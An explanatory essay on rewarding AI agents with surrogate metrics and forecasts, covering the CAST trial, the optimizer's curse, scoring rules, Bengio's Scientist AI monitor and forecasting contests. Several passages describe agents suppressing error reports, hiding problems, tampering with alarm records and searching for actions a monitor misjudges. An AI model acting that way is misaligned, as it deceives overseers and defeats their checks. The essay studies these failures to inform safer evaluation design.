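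Online companies rely heavily on surrogates, and the single number a company uses to decide whether a change succeeded is often based on one or more of them. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines the short-run effect of a change as its effect after seven days or after a typical experiment, whose length varies widely across platforms. The simplest method takes the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure. OpenAI made a similar assumption in the trial before the GPT-4o update when it treated users' early approval as evidence that the change was good for them.

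### The heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) says nobody knew whether treating these beats reduced the risk. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the trial tested whether they also prevented deaths.

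Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Doctors first gave patients a drug openly to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial therefore had extra beats that a drug could suppress, so the early sign was as favourable as it could be. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

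| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths came from the rhythm problems they were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

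A second early sign might not have revealed the harm either. The final report found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, worsening heart failure or a new heart attack. The mechanism behind the deaths was still unknown in 1991. The extra beats were a sign of danger in untreated patients, but the drugs must also have affected survival in a way the heartbeat count didn't capture, which violates Prentice's condition.

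Experience with the drugs hadn't revealed the problem either. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) notes that drug company records of more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of it. If those patients had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused about 145 extra deaths in ten months. They may have been different kinds of patients, but more likely the deaths went unnoticed because heart patients often die anyway, and a doctor who loses one has no reason to suspect the drug. CAST had only about a quarter as many patients on the drugs, but it also had a placebo group for comparison.

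### What changes when an agent optimizes the sign

A surrogate can predict the outcome in old records because something else caused both. In the company's records, careful programmers wrote patches with few error reports and few break-ins. A change that reduces error reports without more careful programming would not change the number of break-ins. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term benefits. In the worst case, short-term engagement with a product rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

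The old records also cover only what people did at the time. The programmers had no reason to hide errors, because nobody judged them by their error reports. An agent trained to have few error reports does have a reason, and suppressing the reports is often easier than fixing the code. Suppose half of the agent's patches are faulty, but it suppresses the reports from four in five of the faulty ones. Then 90 percent of its patches have no reports, as in the earlier calculation, and the index still predicts a cost of 1.5. The true cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5, so the agent is worse than the programmers by 1, although the index rates it as better by 1. Among its patches without reports, the average cost is 3.2, compared with 1 in the old records.

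Some of the loss comes from choosing the highest score. Suppose the index equals the true value of an action plus a random error, and both vary by the same amount across actions. If an agent picks the best of 1,000 actions by the index, the chosen action will score about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above average but will be worth only about 2.3. The action is still good, so random errors only shrink the gain. Hiding error reports is more damaging because it raises the score while lowering the value, and an agent that searches harder is more likely to find such an action. A surrogate that has predicted the results of a dozen ordinary experiments has therefore not been tested on the actions an agent will choose once the surrogate is its reward.

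Developers can reduce the problem by checking the surrogate against real outcomes throughout training. Liu and colleagues turn their judge's preferences into a reward by comparing each position with a few reference positions whose results they know. After every four updates, they propose new reference positions, mostly from the agent's recent games, and adopt them only if the resulting reward still ranks other recent games in roughly the same order as their final scores. The payments company could also follow a random sample of the agent's patches for a year and refit its index. But the results would describe the agent as it was a year earlier, and training would have kept rewarding low error counts in the meantime.

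## Rewarding an action on a forecast of its consequences

The payments company can refit its index because each year's outcomes eventually arrive. Other consequences take decades. Christiano gives the example of an AI that helps with basic science because the research may one day improve cancer treatment. He doesn't think any agent could learn from feedback delayed by, say, 40 years. The only real approach he sees is to reward an action based on the long-run consequences the evaluator expects it to have.

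Such a reward combines a prediction with a value judgment. In the two-patch example, the prediction is a 10 percent chance of a break-in, and the value judgment is that a break-in is worth −50. With both, an evaluator can give the fast patch 9 − 5 = 4 on the first day, and training will favour the slow one. Unlike a rating given a year later, the forecast lowers the reward for every fast patch by the expected loss, so the evaluator does not need to wait for a break-in.

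Developers can let the agent act, then give the evaluator the observed short-term effects as evidence for its forecast. A surrogate turns an early sign into a score by a fixed rule, while an evaluator can consider what produced the sign. If error reports drop to zero, an evaluator who knows that the agent could have suppressed them can give the drop less weight. Developers can also give a best-guess reward immediately and revise it as they learn more, though the agent then has a reason to keep problems hidden until the last revision.

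The value judgment needs a unit, because the evaluator may be unsure what the user cares about. Christiano suggests using, for example, the number of dollars that would make up for choosing one action over another. The choice of unit can distort the result. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the user will come to regard money as nearly worthless, so that a decision normally worth 10 dollars would be worth 100,000 dollars. The average is then about 1,010 dollars, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. He therefore prefers a combination whose value is more stable, such as a minute of the user's time plus a small fraction of a day's income.

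Long-term forecasts are also noisy. To measure the effect of a cup of coffee on Alice, an evaluator could estimate her happiness in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtract. But the errors in the two estimates would be far larger than any effect of the coffee. Christiano's partial solution is for the evaluator to compare the two actions directly. In the two-patch example, the true difference is 3. If the evaluator values each patch separately with a typical error of 10, it rates the wrong patch higher 42 percent of the time. If it estimates the difference directly with a typical error of 2, it rates the wrong patch higher 7 percent of the time. Two agents can then compete, each proposing an action and getting a reward for how much better its proposal is than the other's. The company can usually carry out only one proposal, so the evaluator has to guess what the other would have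 done.

### A limit on how well the agent can plan

Christiano acknowledges that if the reward contains the evaluator's predictions, the agent's long-term reasoning can become no better than the evaluator's. He named the same drawback in his exchange with Dai, where an evaluator who rejects every unexplained action also loses the good ones. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner accepted a similar restriction when he described a training method whose forward-looking feedback doesn't reward plans people can't understand.

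Evaluators can relax the limit by reasoning that similar plans have worked before. Christiano thinks this reasoning is too useful to leave out, but an evaluator who relies on it will also count past cases that looked like successes only because alarms had been disabled.

His proposed solution is iterated amplification, where copies of the model help the evaluator. People can't check a 40-year forecast without waiting 40 years, but they can check right away whether a single step of reasoning is sound. Developers would train a model to reason well step by step, then run the process for much longer than any person could. This works only if small errors don't accumulate. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9 percent of the time and one mistake spoils the result, the forecast is sound only 37 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on toy problems that didn't involve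 predicting an uncertain future, so the results don't show whether it produces good forecasts.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

A forecaster whose pay doesn't depend on accuracy may say whatever is convenient. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, a common example, sets a penalty of (p − o)², where *p* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes a break-in has a 10 percent chance, reporting 10 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.09. Reporting 0 gives 0.10, and every other report also gives more than 0.09.

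Simpler formulas can fail to reward honest forecasts. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, the same forecaster would have an average penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10 percent and 0.10 for reporting 0, so they would do best to report no danger.

The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to estimate rare harms carefully. A forecaster who believes that the risk is one in 1,000 but reports zero increases their expected loss by only a millionth of a point. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the reported probability, so a forecaster who reports zero has an infinite loss if the event happens.

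The economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to forecast the results of decisions. For the patches, the company could open two markets in a contract that pays a dollar if a break-in occurs within the year. The exchange would cancel all trades in the first market unless the company merges the fast patch, and all trades in the second unless it merges the slow one. A price of 10 cents in the first market is then a forecast of a 10 percent risk with the fast patch. Such an obscure question may attract few traders, so Hanson also designed an automated trader that always offers a price. For a yes-or-no question, a sponsor can cap the trader's losses at, for example, 69 dollars.

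Scoring rules and markets both eventually need a known outcome, but the company can reward the agent before then, based on a forecast. It can reward the forecaster once the outcome is known, or choose forecasters by their record on questions that have already resolved.

Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If a company reorganizes, for example, nobody will learn whether it would have kept its engineers otherwise. For such cases, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, in which each group of skilled forecasters earns more the closer it comes to predicting another group's forecast. Because the groups don't communicate, each group's best guess is usually the forecast that the evidence supports.

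The method discourages forecasters from using knowledge that only they have. A forecaster who knows what the missing input check was for might believe the risk is 10 percent but expect the other group to settle on 1 percent. Reporting 1 percent would then earn the better score. That is a serious drawback here, because the evaluator most needs a forecast when one party knows something the others don't. Copies of the same language model might also agree because they learned from the same documents, whether or not the documents were right.

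### "Given that we act" and "because we act"

An honest and accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the forecaster was asked the wrong question. Suppose half of the payments company's systems face the public internet and half are internal. The company knows that internal systems attract few attackers, so it usually removes the input check from them and keeps it on the public-facing ones.

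| System | Risk of a break-in with the check | Risk without the check | Where the company removes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 10% of systems |
| Internal | 1% | 2% | 90% of systems |

Removing the check doubles the risk for both kinds of system. But nine in ten systems without the check are internal, so the average risk among them is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 percent. Nine in ten systems with the check are public, and the average risk among them is 9.1 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of system a patch is for would correctly give a 3.8 percent risk *given that* the company removes the check and 9.1 percent given that it doesn't. Traders in Hanson's two markets would arrive at the same prices.

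Using these numbers as a reward teaches the agent that removing checks makes systems safer. Once the agent removes them everywhere, the average risk is 11 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if it had kept them all. Statisticians write the first kind of forecast as P(H | a), the probability of harm H among cases where someone took action *a*. A reward needs the second kind, written P(H | do(a)), which is the probability of harm if someone steps in and makes *a* happen regardless of the usual reasons for it.

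Telling forecasters which systems are public would solve the problem in this example. The problem is harder to solve when the decision itself reveals information that forecasters lack. If a board dismisses its chief executive mostly when it has private bad news, traders will expect the company to do badly given a dismissal, even if the dismissal would help. The company could make one decision in 100 at random and cancel all bets on the other 99. A random choice reveals nothing, so the two kinds of forecast would match. But traders would tie up their money for a one-in-100 chance that the bet counts, and the company would sometimes have to make a choice it believes is wrong.

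An agent's own choices cause the same confusion. At first, an agent might remove input checks only where it knows this is harmless. An evaluator who notices this would be right to expect little harm when the agent removes a check. But training on that expectation encourages the agent to remove checks elsewhere, and the expectation stops being true.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Picking the option with the highest forecast overstates its value, as picking the action with the highest surrogate score does, even if every forecast is right on average. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler introduced this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose two patches are both worth 0, and a separate coin flip makes each forecast either 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher forecast is 1 three times in four and -1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. *Optimizer's Information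 Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

In a larger example, an evaluator chooses among 100 options. Their true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast errors have the same spread, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Half of the variation in the forecasts comes from error, so the chosen option is worth on average only half its forecast, about 1.8.

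An evaluator can correct each forecast by multiplying it by *v*/(*v* + *e*), the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from differences in the true values. Here *v* is the variance of the true values and *e* is the variance of the errors. In this example the share is one half, and the corrected forecast of 1.8 is right on average.

If every forecast is equally reliable, the correction doesn't change which option comes first. Halving all rewards in the training formula for the two patches has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, so the agent moves more slowly in the same direction. The correction matters when the alternative is well understood. A familiar option certain to be worth 2 loses to an uncorrected forecast of 3.5 but beats the corrected forecast of 1.8. The correction also matters when some forecasts are more reliable than others. An option with a forecast of 3 and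 an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while one with a forecast of 2.5 and an error variance of 0.25 is worth 2.

*Valuing Winners* shows that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. A company that only wants to pick the best patch needs a good ranking, while one that has to justify its choice or plan a budget around the results needs an accurate estimate of the winner's value.

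*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the common practice of fitting a model to past data, using it to help choose a decision rule, and then using a model to estimate the rule's benefit. Practitioners defend such estimates on the grounds that the models are accurate and well calibrated, that the data came from random assignment, that they chose the right family of models, or that they checked the results on separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that the winner's curse can produce large false benefits even when all of these conditions hold, and they illustrate the problem with a simulation of matching refugees to places to live.

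Random errors only shrink the gain from choosing. But an agent under training generates its own options rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it can learn to vary the features that evaluators misjudge. In the table below, an evaluator who believes that errors are random halves every forecast. In the last two rows, the agent has tripled the spread of the errors. In the last row, the options that the evaluator overrates most also tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, as you would expect when the evaluator overrates an option because it hides a danger.

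| Errors among the 100 options | Average best forecast | Value the evaluator expects after halving | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same spread as the true values | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Three times the spread | 7.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Three times the spread, larger for worse options | 6.6 | 3.3 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the company would have done better to pick an option at random. An evaluator might notice that the forecasts now vary far more than true values usually do and reduce them further. With three times the spread, the new correction is a tenth, which gives the right answer of 0.8. But in the last row, the same method gives an expected value of 0.9 for an option worth −0.5. Forecasts alone can't reveal that the errors and the harms are correlated, so the evaluator has to check some of the chosen options by other means.

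### Blocking actions above a risk threshold

A developer can refuse to carry out any action whose predicted probability of harm is too high, instead of subtracting the forecast harm from the reward. With a limit of 5 percent, the payments company would reject the fast patch without having to weigh the harm of a break-in against the benefit of a faster program. However, the predicted probability may be wrong.

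Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when even its most pessimistic member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too. Because some theories are more plausible than others, the method weights each one by how well it fits the data and ignores those with too little weight.

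Suppose three theories about the fast patch are left after the company has studied its records.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't look for this weakness | 70% | 1% |
| Attackers look for it occasionally | 25% | 5% |
| Attackers already know about it | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 5 percent. To get the bound, the company chooses a cut-off α and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more likely ones. With α = 0.1, the third theory drops out because its weight of 5 percent is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound is 5 percent. With α = 0.04, the third theory stays and the bound is 60 percent.

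Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every moment with a probability of at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight. If the company accepts a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, and the true theory started with a weight of 1 percent, α has to be below 0.0005, so a theory with 0.05 percent of the total weight can block an action. The company also can't calculate the right α, because it doesn't know which theory is true and so doesn't know that theory's starting weight.

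The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates with a starting weight above zero, and that someone can compute the weights. If no theory on the list connects input checks with break-ins, the bound gives no protection, however small α is. The paper also leaves open how to obtain data on what counts as harm. A second, simpler version of the result requires independent observations drawn from the same source, and it guarantees the bound only after an unspecified amount of data.

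They tested the idea in a game with ten levers. Each lever gives a random reward around an average that the player has to discover, and the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, ending the game. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α near 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the player earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as using the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The weighted average needs no α, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound in practice.

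Even when the researchers gave the game's safeguard the true probabilities and a limit of 10 percent per action, the player often died, because 25 actions at 10 percent each give a 93 percent chance of an explosion. Similarly, if the payments company merged 200 patches a year, each with a 1 percent risk of causing a break-in, it would have an 87 percent chance of at least one. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, it would have to limit the risk of each patch to about 0.026 percent.

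The method also handles one kind of hidden harm. Suppose one theory is that an alarm goes off when an intruder breaks in, and a rival theory is that it goes off when the system *records* an intruder. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the safeguard keeps considering both. If the developer counts tampering with the records as a harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper. If that attempt succeeded, the data would favour the wrong theory.

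### The agent or a separate model as forecaster

The agent often knows best what its action will do, but it also benefits from a favorable forecast. Suppose the fast patch earns a reward of 9 − 50r, where *r* is the agent's own report of the risk. An agent that believes the risk is 10 percent will report zero unless it is penalized for inaccuracy. Suppose the company also subtracts *k* times the report's Brier score when the year is over. The agent's best report is then its true belief minus 25/k, so it still reports zero with k = 250 but reports 9 percent with k = 2,500.

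That is nearly honest, but the penalty is now very large. An honest forecast of a 10 percent risk loses 0.09 on average before scaling, so the agent loses about 225 for submitting the fast patch. It will therefore avoid any action with an uncertain result, even a patch worth 100. It could also improve its score by making its forecasts come true.

A separate forecaster that is not rewarded for the choice of patch avoids both problems. Bengio leads LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build such a forecaster, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that it estimate the probability that another AI's action will do harm, and raise a warning if the probability passes a threshold or if harm is likely under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. The forecaster can also refuse questions with an extremely improbable premise, because a probability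 estimate conditional on something that almost never happens can be badly wrong.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how they would keep the forecaster from acquiring goals. Its training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Developers would never adjust it based on what its forecasts caused. If they later learned the results of its forecasts, they could use them only as ordinary facts in a future version's training data.

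The last rule matters because forecasts can change what they describe. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the forecaster publishes 5 percent, but an 80 percent chance if it publishes 80 percent, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate, so a forecaster with an interest in the bank's failure could publish the second without losing accuracy. In the proposed design, separate code that people can audit chooses between such forecasts, for example by preferring the one with the lower predicted risk. The forecaster also estimates risks in the do() form, comparing what would happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it didn't.

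The system withholds an answer if releasing it raises the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. The increase reflects roughly how many times larger the risk becomes. Raising a risk from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 adds 2.3, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.8. A limit of 1 would therefore block the first and allow the second, although the second adds about a thousand times as many cases of harm. The scale suits catastrophes, where any increase is serious, but not ordinary losses. The rule also assumes that withholding the answer is safe, which is false if the answer is an urgent repair.

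Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster. They bound the probability by multiplying the largest share of dangerous forecasters among untrained ones with similar error by how much training can increase that share. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a forecaster that monitors a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If one forecaster in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since neither the share nor the increase from training can be computed directly in practice.

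The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, but a missing input check is a single error. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which an evaluator of patches has most reason to fear. Nor does it rule out an agent looking for actions whose risk the forecaster underestimates, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. If developers give blocked actions a low reward, training itself will search for actions with underestimated risk. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends using the forecaster alongside independent checks and operational controls.

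The design doesn't yet exist as a working system. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

A separate forecaster has no stake in the patch, but it may also lack the agent's knowledge. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the monitoring AI must be "at least as smart" as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that, if developers had a trustworthy AI of that ability, it is unclear why they would use the untrusted one. One answer is that proposing a good patch and estimating its risk are different tasks,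 and developers might train a copy of the agent only to estimate risk, rewarding it only for accuracy. The copy would start with everything the agent learned in training, but not what the agent found out while working on the patch. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were also copies of the agent and could barely tell good patches from bad ones, but nobody had trained them to forecast. Such training needs questions with known answers, and most of those will concern events that resolve within months, so using the copy to judge a consequence ten years away assumes that its skill carries over to much longer forecasts.

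## How accurate forecasts of consequences are

Several companies now build AI systems that only forecast, and public contests compare their accuracy with people's. The questions are mostly about what will happen, while an evaluator needs to know what a particular action will cause.

Contest organizers usually average the Brier score over many questions, and a lower score is better. Suppose one of ten patches leads to a break-in. A forecaster who gives every patch a 10 percent risk has nine errors of 0.1² = 0.01 and one of 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who gives the bad patch 60 percent and the others 5 percent averages about 0.018. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The first forecaster beats that score just by knowing how common break-ins are, but those forecasts don't help an evaluator choose among the ten patches.

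### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus (market questions), and software generates the other half from data series such as stock prices (dataset questions). Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted difficulty-adjusted Brier scores into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier). According to Epoch AI, a perfect score is 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. Without the difficulty adjustment, the first forecaster of the ten patches would score 70 and the second about 86.

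The public's median forecast ranked second in 2024, just below the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The table shows how the gap between AI systems and superforecasters has closed. Its April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, its July figures from Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, and its August figures from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026).

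| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score, all questions (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5, the best model) |
| April 2026 | Index, market questions (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 (the best system) |
| July 2026 | Index, all questions | 69.3 | 67.7 (Foresight-v3, in fourth place) |
| August 2026 | Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

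The superforecasters' market score fell by almost five points between April and August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. It fell because the index's scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and that difficulty had risen. Scores can therefore be compared within a row but not across dates.

In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds expected AI systems to match superforecasters in November. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the British company Cassi, searches for current information and then combines forecasts from several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one the institute measured would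 appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

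### How much of the score comes from the market price

ForecastBench gives participants the prediction platform's price for each market question. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that a forecaster who submitted that price would score 70.9 on the index. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, a correction needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the market on an uncorrected test, which is reasonable evidence in their favour because other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis.

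The institute also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. They score 68.1 with the price and only 51.5, barely better than guessing, without it.

This matters for an evaluator of patches, because no market has priced the risk of deleting a particular input check. The score of 51.5 probably underestimates the best systems, since the baseline models lack the search tools and other aids that outside teams add. But a system that scores 76.6 when it can see a market price could do much worse without one. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions and found that it only matched the market. The system's explanations described heavy reliance on market-based trackers.

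### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat systems from four startups that had raised more than 15 million dollars in total.

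The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, so Metaculus separately matches a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Did the professionals win by a significant margin? |
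|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

As a team, the bots had nearly caught up with the professionals by summer 2026, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Choosing the right bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An evaluator who averages the forecasts of many mediocre models can therefore do far worse than one who first checks which models have good records.

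AI forecasts are cheap enough for an evaluator to use often. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That is still much more than the price of a judgment by a strong AI model, which Lambert estimates at less than a cent, so developers could afford AI forecasts for important actions but not for every answer in a training run.

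### Predicting what an action will cause

To judge a patch, an evaluator needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of a break-in if the company merges the patch. Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones because if the company merges the slow patch, the forecast for the fast patch can never be checked against an outcome.

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post that draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, reports that the systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The researchers thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. Cassi, by contrast, is confident in its own system's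 conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, though a company's confidence in its product is weak evidence. The institute is preparing a new test.

A conditional forecast estimates what happens given an action, so even an accurate one can mislead an evaluator who needs to know what the action causes. The researchers suggested that AI could reduce this problem by estimating the risk with and without the check for each combination of background facts, such as whether a system faces the public internet and whether it stores card numbers. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. If the list of facts leaves out one that drives both the decision and the harm, the forecast will still be wrong. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how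 well it works.

The institute now uses Freeciv to measure this skill because researchers can change a single decision and compare the results, as in Liu and colleagues' replays.

Randomized experiments also measure what an action causes, so researchers can test whether a model predicts their results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

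This is much better evidence for an evaluator than a contest result, since it concerns the effects of doing something. But a correlation measures whether the model gets the pattern of larger and smaller effects right, so a model that doubled the size of every effect could still have a high correlation. Survey experiments also record what people say soon after reading a text, and models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people react to texts. They may have much less information about how one company's software will behave after a change. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could barely tell which patches would pass their tests, although the tests produce results within minutes.

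### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, but some forecasters lose accuracy more slowly than others. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen within 300 days as ordinary forecasters were within 60 days. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months, which is long enough to include a log file that fills a disk after four months but usually too short to include a break-in that happens within a year.

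The evidence on longer horizons comes from human forecasters. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

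The study tested forecasts of things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Most countries without nuclear weapons don't acquire them in any given decade, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right. Many consequences of AI actions are less stable. For example, the risk from a missing input check depends on attackers' methods, which may change within months.

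Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts over periods of years. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible way to test long-range forecasts without waiting, by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and having it forecast from an earlier date. Researchers could then score the forecasts immediately, provided that no later knowledge had leaked in.

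### Training forecasters on outcomes

Developers can also use past questions to improve their systems. Hindustan Times describes how startups give a bot a snapshot of old data, have it forecast something that has since happened, and compare the forecast with the result. They can then change the bot's instructions and run the same question again. This wouldn't work with a human forecaster, who would remember the answer. Other developers use a system's score on resolved questions directly as a reward in training.

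For new questions, each reward takes weeks or months to arrive. Outcomes are also noisy, so a single result can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and a careful forecaster says 70 percent while a reckless one says 95 percent. If the event happens, the careful forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and the reckless one's is only 0.0025. The reckless forecaster therefore gets the better score 70 percent of the time, even though its average penalty is higher (0.27 against 0.21). After ten such questions, it is still ahead 15 percent of the time.

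In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the reasoning in 150 attempts by advanced AI agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors, such as overstating evidence or changing probabilities without enough support, predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. Training on outcomes alone would therefore have rewarded much of the bad reasoning. The errors may still do harm that a sample of only 30 questions was too small to show.

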